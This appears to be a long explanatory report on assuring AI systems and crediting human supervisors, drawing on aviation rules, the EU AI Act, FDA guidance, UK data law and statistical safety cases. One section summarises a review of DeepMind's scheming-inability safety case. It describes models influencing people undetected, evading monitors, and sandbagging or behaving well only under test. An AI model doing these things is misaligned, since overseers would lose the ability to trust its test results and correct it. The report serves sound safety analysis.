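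Arithmetic provides another reason. Regulators commonly limit how often each kind of failure may occur on a large airliner. If a manufacturer tried to demonstrate those limits by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence and no failures, it would need the following:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free test hours | Does EASA accept AI at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
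| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | No |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | No |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes, for supervised learning |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need one year to complete the tests for level C, and 10,000 years for level A. Makers of conventional software avoid this problem by showing that they developed it rigorously, without estimating how often it fails. They can trace the code to written requirements. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so EASA asks for evidence about the data and about how well the model performs on cases it has not seen. The limits in the table apply to a whole aircraft function, so a manufacturer can reduce the reliability it needs from the AI by adding an independent backup.

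Aircraft engineers, like carmakers, can often build a critical function from two independent parts, each at a lower assurance level than the function itself. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside an AI component, at least until it has more experience. A conventional backup outside the component can still take over when a monitor detects a bad output. But EASA allows this extra protection only to cover gaps in the evidence about the model's training and explainability, not to make up for a poor safety assessment.

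### From guidance to rules

Issue 02 is guidance. On 10 November 2025 EASA began turning this work into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that comments were open for three months. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation.

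The proposal keeps the two scales. EASA told Halldale that organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. Records from this monitoring could eventually give EASA the operating experience it lacks for more critical uses.

The second proposal matters for any credit given to pilots and controllers, because a manufacturer that relies on a pilot to correct its AI also relies on whoever trains and licenses that pilot. EASA's terms of reference for this work list the regulations on aircrew and on controllers' licences, among others.

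### Level 3 and a discount for safer systems

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft called Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be present remotely or not at all.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a lay summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee such systems. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system alerts them. With delegated oversight, a separate automatic system does the job of the watchful person. mefby also describes a discount for a *net safety benefit*: if an AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one. The discount would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. These details come from a summary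 of a draft, so a manufacturer should check them against EASA's final text before planning on them.

Remote oversight resembles an operator's response to an alarm at a chemical plant, and it makes sense to test it against the same conditions. An operator who oversees 20 drones can't help if the AI fails to notice its own mistake and never raises the alert. Delegated oversight doesn't rely on people who may be tired or distracted, but the overseeing system could miss the same errors as the AI, for example if both learned from the same data. Its developers would have to measure what share of the AI's real errors it catches, just as they would for a person.

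The argument for the discount is that regulators traditionally consider what happens when a system fails but not the accidents it prevents. Suppose a warning system would prevent eight accidents in every 100 million flights and cause one. If stricter evidence would delay it by two years, and there are 50 million flights a year, the delay would result in seven more accidents overall.

The objection is that weaker evidence leaves more doubt about how many accidents the system causes. If less rigorous development let through design errors that raised the one accident to five, the system would still do more good than harm, but at nine it would do more harm than good. A discount is therefore easiest to defend when the benefit is much larger than the worst plausible harm. If the benefit depends on pilots obeying the warning, the manufacturer also needs evidence that they do.

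### When a checked tool needs no qualification

EASA takes a different approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. Normally an organisation must *qualify* a tool it relies on, or show that it is dependable enough for its job. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on unverified output for a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Developers of aviation software have long followed a similar rule for conventional tools.

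Suppose an airline uses AI to look for cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts:

| What the inspector does | Does someone fully and independently verify the output? |
|---|---|
| Examines every image before seeing the AI's result | Yes, if the inspector can reliably find the cracks |
| Examines every image with the AI's marks in view | Fully, but not independently |
| Examines only the images the AI flags | Independently at best, and never for the images the AI clears |

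The first arrangement could avoid qualification, but it saves the inspector no time. The rule is more useful for work that is easier to check than to do. An AI might spend an hour searching for a crew roster that keeps every flight staffed, and ordinary software could then check the roster against every rule on working hours in seconds. The airline would have to trust the checking software, but engineers know how to assure simple programs of that kind.

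The exemption applies only to what the check covers. A roster can comply with every rule on working hours and still assign an inexperienced crew to a difficult airport. If the airline also relies on the AI to avoid such assignments, the airline needs either another check or evidence about the AI.

### How a person earns the credit

In the same conference paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Under the car and chemical industries' rules, a driver or operator likewise reduces the required evidence only if they can do what the analysis assumes.

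A cautious assurer would first set the assurance level as if the system worked alone, then lower it only as far as measurements of the person allow. To credit a person with a tenfold reduction in risk at 95 percent confidence, the assurer would need to see that person handle 29 realistic test failures without a mistake, 46 with one mistake, or 61 with two. The assurer should count each person only once. For example, if engineers have already rated a hazard as mild because the pilot would correct it, they cannot also list the pilot as a separate safeguard.

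A good record of driving or flying is weak evidence that a person can supervise a machine that is nearly always right. Manufacturers may object that drivers and pilots have earned credit for decades without such tests, but most of that experience comes from people who were controlling the vehicle themselves. A stronger objection is that some emergencies are too dangerous or too rare to stage realistically. Simulators can help, but where no convincing test exists, the assurer should give the person little or no credit and accept that the machine will need more evidence. This will sometimes delay a system that would have been safe.

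The credit given to a human supervisor can also shrink as the AI improves. Suppose an AI driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the person supervising it misses one mistake in 100, so a crash happens once in 100,000 hours. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the supervisor relaxes and misses one in ten, the crash rate stays the same. A manufacturer that still credited the supervisor with catching 99 mistakes in 100 would wrongly report a tenfold drop in crashes.

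The invented screening service faces the same problem. Its AI clears 100 diseased scans a year. If the clinical director will accept no more than 10 wrong all-clears a year, the service needs a tenfold credit for its reviewers. But if its inserted-scan test can show only that reviewers have a catch rate of at least 75 percent, the service can claim no more than a fourfold credit. It could switch to an AI that misses no more than 40 diseased scans a year, but it would then have to test the reviewers again, because the scans the better AI still misses may also be the hardest for people.

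## Find the legal tier that the human role puts the system in

An engineer can justify a lower assurance level by measuring how many of an AI's errors a person catches. Few laws require that measurement, but many attach consequences to the human role. Some place a system in a lighter legal tier because a person makes the decision, while others require a person's involvement because the system is risky. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, finds both approaches in British data protection law. Human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and organisations also carry it out to comply.

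### Europe: an exemption for AI that supports human work

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

Article 6(3) can take a system out of the high-risk class, but only if it entered through Annex III. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which might apply to recruitment as follows:

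| What the AI does | Example | Where the person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorts applications by the job they are for | Makes the hiring decision separately |
| Improves finished human work | Polishes a letter that a manager has written | Works before the AI |
| Finds patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the finding | Points out that one manager marks applicants unusually low | Decides before the AI, then reviews what it finds |
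| Prepares for an assessment | Translates applications | Assesses the applicants afterwards |

Having a manager review an AI's recommendation does not by itself satisfy any of these conditions. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call for a narrow reading of all four conditions for the exemption. The draft also appears to rule out a general exemption for systems that pose little risk but meet none of the conditions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Cuatrecasas, a law firm, explains that a company cannot qualify by splitting a system into parts that each look harmless if the parts together materially influence a decision about someone, even if they are separate AI agents.

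An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* points out. Software that predicts how well each applicant would do a job therefore stays high-risk even if a manager studies every application.

Enforcement is the weak point because, as the law firm Freshfields explains, providers declare for themselves that they qualify. They must document their reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, simplified registration but kept both duties. An overoptimistic declaration could still go unnoticed until a national authority asks to see the reasoning.

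### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) notes that this includes making overseers aware of the system's limits and of automation bias. Where appropriate, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or stop the system's output.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so having someone on the loop may be enough. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that the person overseeing the system must catch.

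These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection. Where it does, some of the AI Act's duties, possibly including Article 14, need not apply in full.

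Older systems have a further grace period. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. In 2029, a hospital could therefore buy a screening AI that has never had to meet Article 14.

### The United States: can the clinician check the reasons?

In American law, software that supports medical decisions counts as a medical device unless it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US medical regulator issued on 29 January, interprets them as follows:

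1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, written reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it.

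For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. These measures are not enough for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from information such as blood pressure and weight can avoid FDA's device requirements, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

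FDA's earlier guidance considered urgency under the third criterion, and the revised guidance moves it to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the move leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged and that manufacturers still do not know exactly which decisions count as time-critical. According to National Law Review, FDA will now also consider how automated the software is.

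A more practical change is that FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion and remains a device, although Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the change as a relaxation of that criterion. This protects the manufacturer less than an exemption would, because guidance does not bind FDA and the agency could change its policy.

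The fourth criterion depends on what the manufacturer intends and what information it supplies, so meeting it does not establish what share of the AI's errors clinicians catch. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians could see the AI's sources and still missed most of its errors. The guidance also considers whether a decision is urgent, but clinicians can be short of time for routine decisions too. A manufacturer cannot control how many recommendations a hospital asks each clinician to review per hour, so the hospital has to check this itself.

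### The screening service under both tests

Suppose the invented screening service uses two AI products. One reads scans. The other reads a radiologist's written findings and recommends a follow-up test. Each could advise a radiologist or act alone:

| Product and role | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader advises a radiologist | High-risk | Device, because it analyses images |
| Scan reader issues results alone | High-risk | Device, because it analyses images and no clinician reviews its reasons |
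| Follow-up adviser recommends a test to a radiologist | Probably high-risk | May avoid the device requirements |
| Follow-up adviser sends its recommendation straight to the patient | Probably high-risk | Device, because its user is not a health professional |

In the EU, both products are probably medical devices that an outside body must assess, since European device law normally requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. They are therefore high-risk under Article 6(1), and the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, however carefully a radiologist checks their output.

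In the United States, the scan reader is still a medical device when a radiologist works with it, and its class may stay the same. FDA has put both IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease without a clinician, and software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists in Class II, the middle of its three classes. The manufacturer must still supply different evidence for the two roles.

The human role changes the result only for the follow-up adviser, and only under American law. The exemption would disappear if the manufacturer had the adviser analyze the scan as well as the radiologist's findings. The scan might improve its recommendations, so the manufacturer would have to weigh that improvement against the cost of regulation.

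### Canada: assess the impact, then assign the person

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to administrative decisions by federal departments, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score gives an impact level. As amended in 2025, the directive sets these requirements:

| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Human role |
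|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversed and brief | System may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | System may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High, hard to reverse and lasting | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision |

This order makes it harder to use a reviewer to avoid scrutiny, because a department that adds one to a Level III system is only doing what the directive already requires. A human role can still help lower the impact score, though, because the questionnaire gives points for measures that reduce risk, including letting staff override the system. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available points, the system's impact score falls by 15 percent. A system just inside Level III could then drop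 to Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision.

Some American states also tie human review to risk. *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*, an overview of state laws from Just Tech, describes a 2025 Kentucky law that bases the need for review on the system's risk or its government use. A Virginia law from the same year does not allow AI to make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". That wording alone would not rule out an official who approves every AI decision.

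### Britain: was the involvement meaningful?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK's data protection regulation. Under that article, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that the person involved must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

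The ICO examined how employers use AI in recruitment. Most employers believed their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that it was making them in practice. In one case study, software rates applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager looks closely at the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red rejections count as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button for each.

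On this reasoning, one arrangement can produce some decisions with meaningful human involvement and others without it. In the screening service's bad allocation, a radiologist examines the flagged scans but approves the cleared ones in seconds. The radiologist's involvement would probably be meaningful for the recalls but not for the all-clears.

The ICO says employers can either make the human involvement genuine for every applicant or accept that the decisions are automated and apply legal safeguards. Those safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the new rules as more permissive than the old ones, except for sensitive categories of data. Health data is in one of those categories, so if an all-clear counts as a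 significant decision, a British screening service that let its AI issue all-clears alone would probably need each patient's explicit consent or specific legal authority.

The EU's own data protection regulation keeps the older rule, which bars solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidance that organisations cannot escape this rule "by fabricating human involvement". *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. An assurer could test for this by comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer.

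*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, goes further and calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an opinion that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that opinion in the time available.

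*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the proposed tiers. The most harmful uses would be illegal, systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before use, and simple administrative tasks would face lighter duties. Developers would share responsibility with the organisations that use their systems. These proposals are not law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

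### The incentive to add a reviewer in name only

If having a human reviewer puts a system in a lower legal tier, a company can benefit from adding a reviewer who does very little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. The paper uses *humanwashing* for language about human involvement that makes a system look as good as possible and leaves out its drawbacks. One of its examples is a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a person played a role. A company could have benefited from calling its system "human in the loop" without explaining what the person did.

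To see how large the incentive could be, suppose a British employer receives 10,000 applications a year and rejects 8,000. It has three options:

| Arrangement | Staff time per year | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A manager reads each application for six minutes | 1,000 hours | Meaningful involvement |
| Software decides, and 2 percent of rejected applicants ask for a half-hour review | 80 hours | Automated, with safeguards |
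| A manager spends five seconds approving each result, and the employer calls this human review | 14 hours | Automated, without the required safeguards |

The pretence saves 66 hours compared with openly automating the decisions. If the law banned automated decisions, the employer's alternative would be genuine review, and the pretence would save 986 hours. A strict ban can therefore create a stronger temptation to fake human involvement than a rule that permits automation with safeguards. For this reason, Britain's reform may reduce humanwashing in recruitment, but it may also lead to more rejections that nobody has considered. The temptation remains greatest for health data, where the stricter rule still applies.

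Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is. The ICO found that employers often misdescribe what their staff do, but not that they do so deliberately. Some may believe that a manager who can see every score is reviewing every applicant. Intent matters for punishment, but rejected applicants lose the same protections either way.

When someone claims to have a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the person is helping to train the model or taking part in live decisions. For live decisions, they also ask what effect the person has and what evidence shows it. A regulator could ask how long the person spends on each case, what share of results they overturn and what share of planted errors they catch. A low catch rate would not by itself prove humanwashing, because an organisation may want a person in the decision for moral reasons. But the organisation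 could not then cite that person as a reason for weaker safety rules.

### Three set-ups that the same phrase covers

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* offers a more exact way to describe what a reviewer can do. In it, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a concept from the mathematics of computing called an oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as *real* only if the answer can change which results are still possible. The power to stop the program does not count. This gives three set-ups:

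| Set-up | Real questions | Choosing a driving route | Screening service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Driver accepts or rejects one route | Clerk can hold a result letter but not change the result |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Driver picks from several routes | Radiologist sees the AI's marks and decides |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Driver and software plan the trip together | Radiologist reads first, and another settles any disagreement with the AI |

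Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring does not satisfy the EU's data protection rules, because a person who cannot influence the result is not meaningfully involved. They think it also falls short of the "effective" oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act. The second claim is less certain, because Article 14 lists the power to stop a system among the abilities it covers, and a warehouse robot may need no other oversight. Canada's directive allows trivial monitoring at Levels I and II.

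European data protection guidance currently treats an endpoint action as meaningful, and such an action is enough for Canada's Levels III and IV. FDA's fourth criterion also assumes that a clinician receives a recommendation and then decides. Chiodo and colleagues would like the law to encourage involved interaction, because a person who contributes at several points can see more of how the system reached its result. The law currently gives organisations little credit for human involvement before the final step.

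These categories describe what a person could do, which may be much more than they actually do. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, lenders could make their own decisions after seeing a score, but the EU's top court treated the score itself as an automated decision where lenders relied on it heavily. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the lenders' role had changed from an endpoint action to trivial monitoring.

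The categories also leave out what people can manage and how much time they have to act. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but a person could only realistically answer the questions. Chiodo and colleagues class the 2018 Uber crash as a failure of trivial monitoring, although the safety driver could have taken the wheel and changed the car's path, which seems like more than a power to stop. Either way, the category doesn't show that the car first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

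The more often people and software exchange information in an involved interaction, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. Chiodo and colleagues call this drawback unavoidable. It is a serious problem when someone has shaped a language model's answer over dozens of messages, but a milder one in the screening service, where the records would show what the first radiologist, the AI and the second radiologist each concluded.

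The service's preferred allocation exposes a weakness in rules about who makes the *final* decision. When the first radiologist and the AI both clear a scan, ordinary software compares their readings and the all-clear goes out, so no person acts last. In the bad allocation, a radiologist acts last, but after only a glance. Read literally, a rule like Canada's would be satisfied by the glance but might not be by the independent reading. The ICO's test gives a more sensible result in both cases because it depends on how much influence the person had before the decision took effect.

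## Build the safety argument with and without a human supervisor

Suppose the screening service's office agent writes 100,000 result letters a year, and a clerk approves each one. The clinical director will accept no more than one letter a year that gives a patient the wrong result, and wants to know whether the agent could send the letters alone. Both arrangements need an assurance case with the same main claim, that fewer than one letter in 100,000 is wrong. The supporting claims differ:

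| | Clerk approves every letter | Agent sends letters alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | The screen shows the recorded result beside the letter, and the clerk has time to compare them | The software recognises letters it may have got wrong, such as those for patients with two conflicting results |
| Correcting it | The clerk can hold a letter, and tests show that the clerk holds at least 90 percent of wrong ones | The software holds the letter without anyone's help |
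| If nobody is there | No letter goes out | Doubtful letters stay on hold, and the rest go out |
| Errors by the agent | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 letters | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 letters, after any automatic checks |
| Changes that reopen the case | A new agent, a new screen or more letters per clerk | A new agent, a new kind of letter or a new records system |

The supervised case fails if any step between the error and its correction is missing. The autonomous case can fail on errors the software makes with high confidence, because it can hold only the letters it rates as uncertain. The claim that errors are rare therefore has to cover those high-confidence errors.

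Holding a letter also carries some risk, because a patient who needs further tests may wait too long to hear about it, so the service would still need someone to deal with held letters within a day or two. That person makes the arrangement human-assisted, but the safety argument does not rely on them to notice errors in the letters that go out.

### Whole-system evidence

Engineers have less guidance on the human side of these arguments than on the technical side. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects supported by a University of York programme, on subjects from ambulance calls to fruit-picking robots. Only one, on AI in the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for analysing the wider work system (people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings). Preston and colleagues argue that assurance has to cover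 how these parts affect each other. For example, the clerk's catch rate could fall if a colleague left and was not replaced.

They relied on their own judgement to review the projects and did not test whether the wider analysis prevents accidents. There is also little detailed advice on how to do this analysis. In *Human/machine interactions*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks engineers to identify how such interactions could make a system depart from its required behaviour, but lists the practical guidance as "To be determined".

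Removing the clerk would not remove people from the argument. Radiographers would still enter patients' details, and receptionists would still take calls from patients who doubted their results. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, therefore proposes whole-system safety cases for AI with any degree of autonomy. ("Safety case" is the usual name for an assurance case about safety.)

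### How many clean cases are enough

Let *p* be the agent's true rate of wrong letters. If errors are independent, the chance that *n* letters in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assurer who wants 95 percent confidence can rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The highest remaining value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

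When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that the agent gets fewer than one letter in 100,000 wrong, the service needs about 300,000 letters without an error, which is three years' work. One error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 letters, and two to about 630,000.

A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that makes one error in 200,000 letters is twice as good as the target but has only a 22 percent chance of writing 300,000 correct letters in a row. Even an agent ten times as good as the target would fail about one time in four.

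A supervisor reduces the number of clean letters the agent needs. If the clerk catches 90 percent of errors, the agent can make one error in 10,000 letters and the service will still meet its target. Showing that the agent is this good takes about 30,000 clean letters, or less than four months' work. To prove the catch rate, the clerk must catch 29 test errors in a row, which someone with a catch rate of exactly 90 percent would manage less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Other catch rates give other combinations:

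| Catch rate to prove | Test errors, all caught | Clean letters from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for the clerk | 0 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 150,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 3,000 |

The last three rows each combine two results that have 95 percent confidence, so the chance that at least one of the two is wrong could be as high as 10 percent. For 95 percent confidence in the whole argument with a catch rate of 90 percent, the service would need about 37,000 clean letters and 36 caught errors.

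### Why the test errors must be representative

An agent that makes one error in 10,000 letters would take about 290,000 letters to produce 29 errors naturally, which is nearly as long as the test for an agent working alone. The supervised case therefore needs much less testing only if the service plants errors, and the result is reliable only to the extent that those errors resemble real ones.

Suppose half of the agent's real errors are obvious and the clerk catches them all. The other half look plausible and the clerk catches 40 percent of them, so the true catch rate is 70 percent. If the service plants only obvious errors, the clerk will catch all 29, and the test will appear to show a catch rate of at least 90 percent. Three wrong letters a year will then reach patients, instead of the one expected at a 90 percent catch rate.

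The ordinary letters in the test must be representative too. Preston and colleagues cite a study in which AI classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but did much worse on other images. If the screening service opens a clinic that records results differently, three years of clean letters from the old clinics may be weak evidence that the new clinic's letters will be clean.

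### What independence means here

The calculation treats each letter as a separate trial, but one fault can affect many letters. Suppose the agent prepares letters in batches of 300 and could apply the wrong patient list to a whole batch. The 300,000 test letters are then 1,000 trials of that fault. If the test finds no bad batches, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of three in 1,000. The service sends about 333 batches a year, so even that result could not rule out one bad batch a year, with up to 300 wrong letters in it.

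Safeguards can also fail together. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider two machines that each fail once in 10,000 demands. The chance that both fail on the same demand is one in 100 million only if their failures are independent. They argue that nobody can feasibly prove this independence, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. A person and an AI can fail together too, for example if a muddled patient record misleads both the agent and the clerk.

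The supervised case can avoid assuming independence if the service measures how often the clerk catches the agent's own kinds of error.

### Checks that engineers can understand

For conventional systems, engineers can add a nearly complete understanding of how the system works to the test results. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and the assurer knows nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is only about even. If the assurer is already 95 percent confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, it is likely to run another 10*n* hours without failure. A test of 10,000 hours could then support 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and that year's record could support a larger fleet in the next.

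AI may not qualify for this tenfold benefit, because nobody understands a large trained model well enough to have that earlier confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two responses. The *trustworthiness* approach is to try to build confidence in the AI itself through better training, analysis and testing. The *dependability* approach is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can fully check. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second but accept that many systems need some of both.

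One of these simpler systems is a *runtime check*, which examines what the AI is about to do and intervenes if the action would break a rule. For the office agent, ordinary software could compare the result in each letter with the patient's record and hold any letter that does not match. Engineers can verify a program like this thoroughly, so the service would need less evidence that the agent never mismatches results. But the check would pass a letter that repeats an error in the record.

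Runtime checks are much harder to build when the system must interpret what it sees. A conventional navigation system can detect when a drone leaves its permitted airspace, but no simple program can tell whether a scan shows a tumour. A second AI could check the first, though it might miss the same tumours. Cars fall in between, because a simple system can brake for an obstacle ahead but can't prevent every kind of collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side collisions at junctions.

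The fatal Uber crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a car's software fails to flag that its interpretation is unreliable. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A safety case without a human supervisor would have to show that the car slows down when its interpretation keeps changing.

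### A safety case that assumed oversight would work

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if it secretly pursued goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument compared the model with employees. Normal workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so to cause such harm the model would need to be as good as those people at hiding its actions. Tests suggested that it was not.

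*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) concluded that this oversight was "assumed, not evidenced". DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. It also had not shown that AI would get as much scrutiny as employees do. AI can produce more work than people can review, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once.

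The reviewers also found cases in which ordinary oversight of people failed without anyone having to hide anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

In effect, DeepMind's safety argument relied on a supervisor without measuring how often the supervisor catches problems. In DeepMind's own tests, AI models influenced people's decisions undetected in 35 to 56 percent of trials, which gives some reason for concern. Barrett and colleagues recommend measuring how well reviewers and automatic monitors perform in realistic tests where the AI tries to evade them. They also recommend limiting the safety claim to places where the specified oversight is in use.

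DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document to approve deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. The review does not independently support Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, because Bloomfield worked on both.

One of their objections also applies to the autonomous case. A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability, or behave well only during the test. Trials without failures would then not be representative, however many there were, and the 3/*n* rule does not correct for this.

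### What driverless cars' crash records show

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of what happens after a company removes the driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without one in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
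|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, using reports that American law requires it to file. The human crash rates come from police records in the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

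Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. These are small numbers, but the difference is too large to be luck. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could correspond to as many as nine crashes, which would still be about 85 percent fewer than for human drivers.

The comparison has other limits. The human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, and its cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record therefore supports a claim only about driving in these cities.

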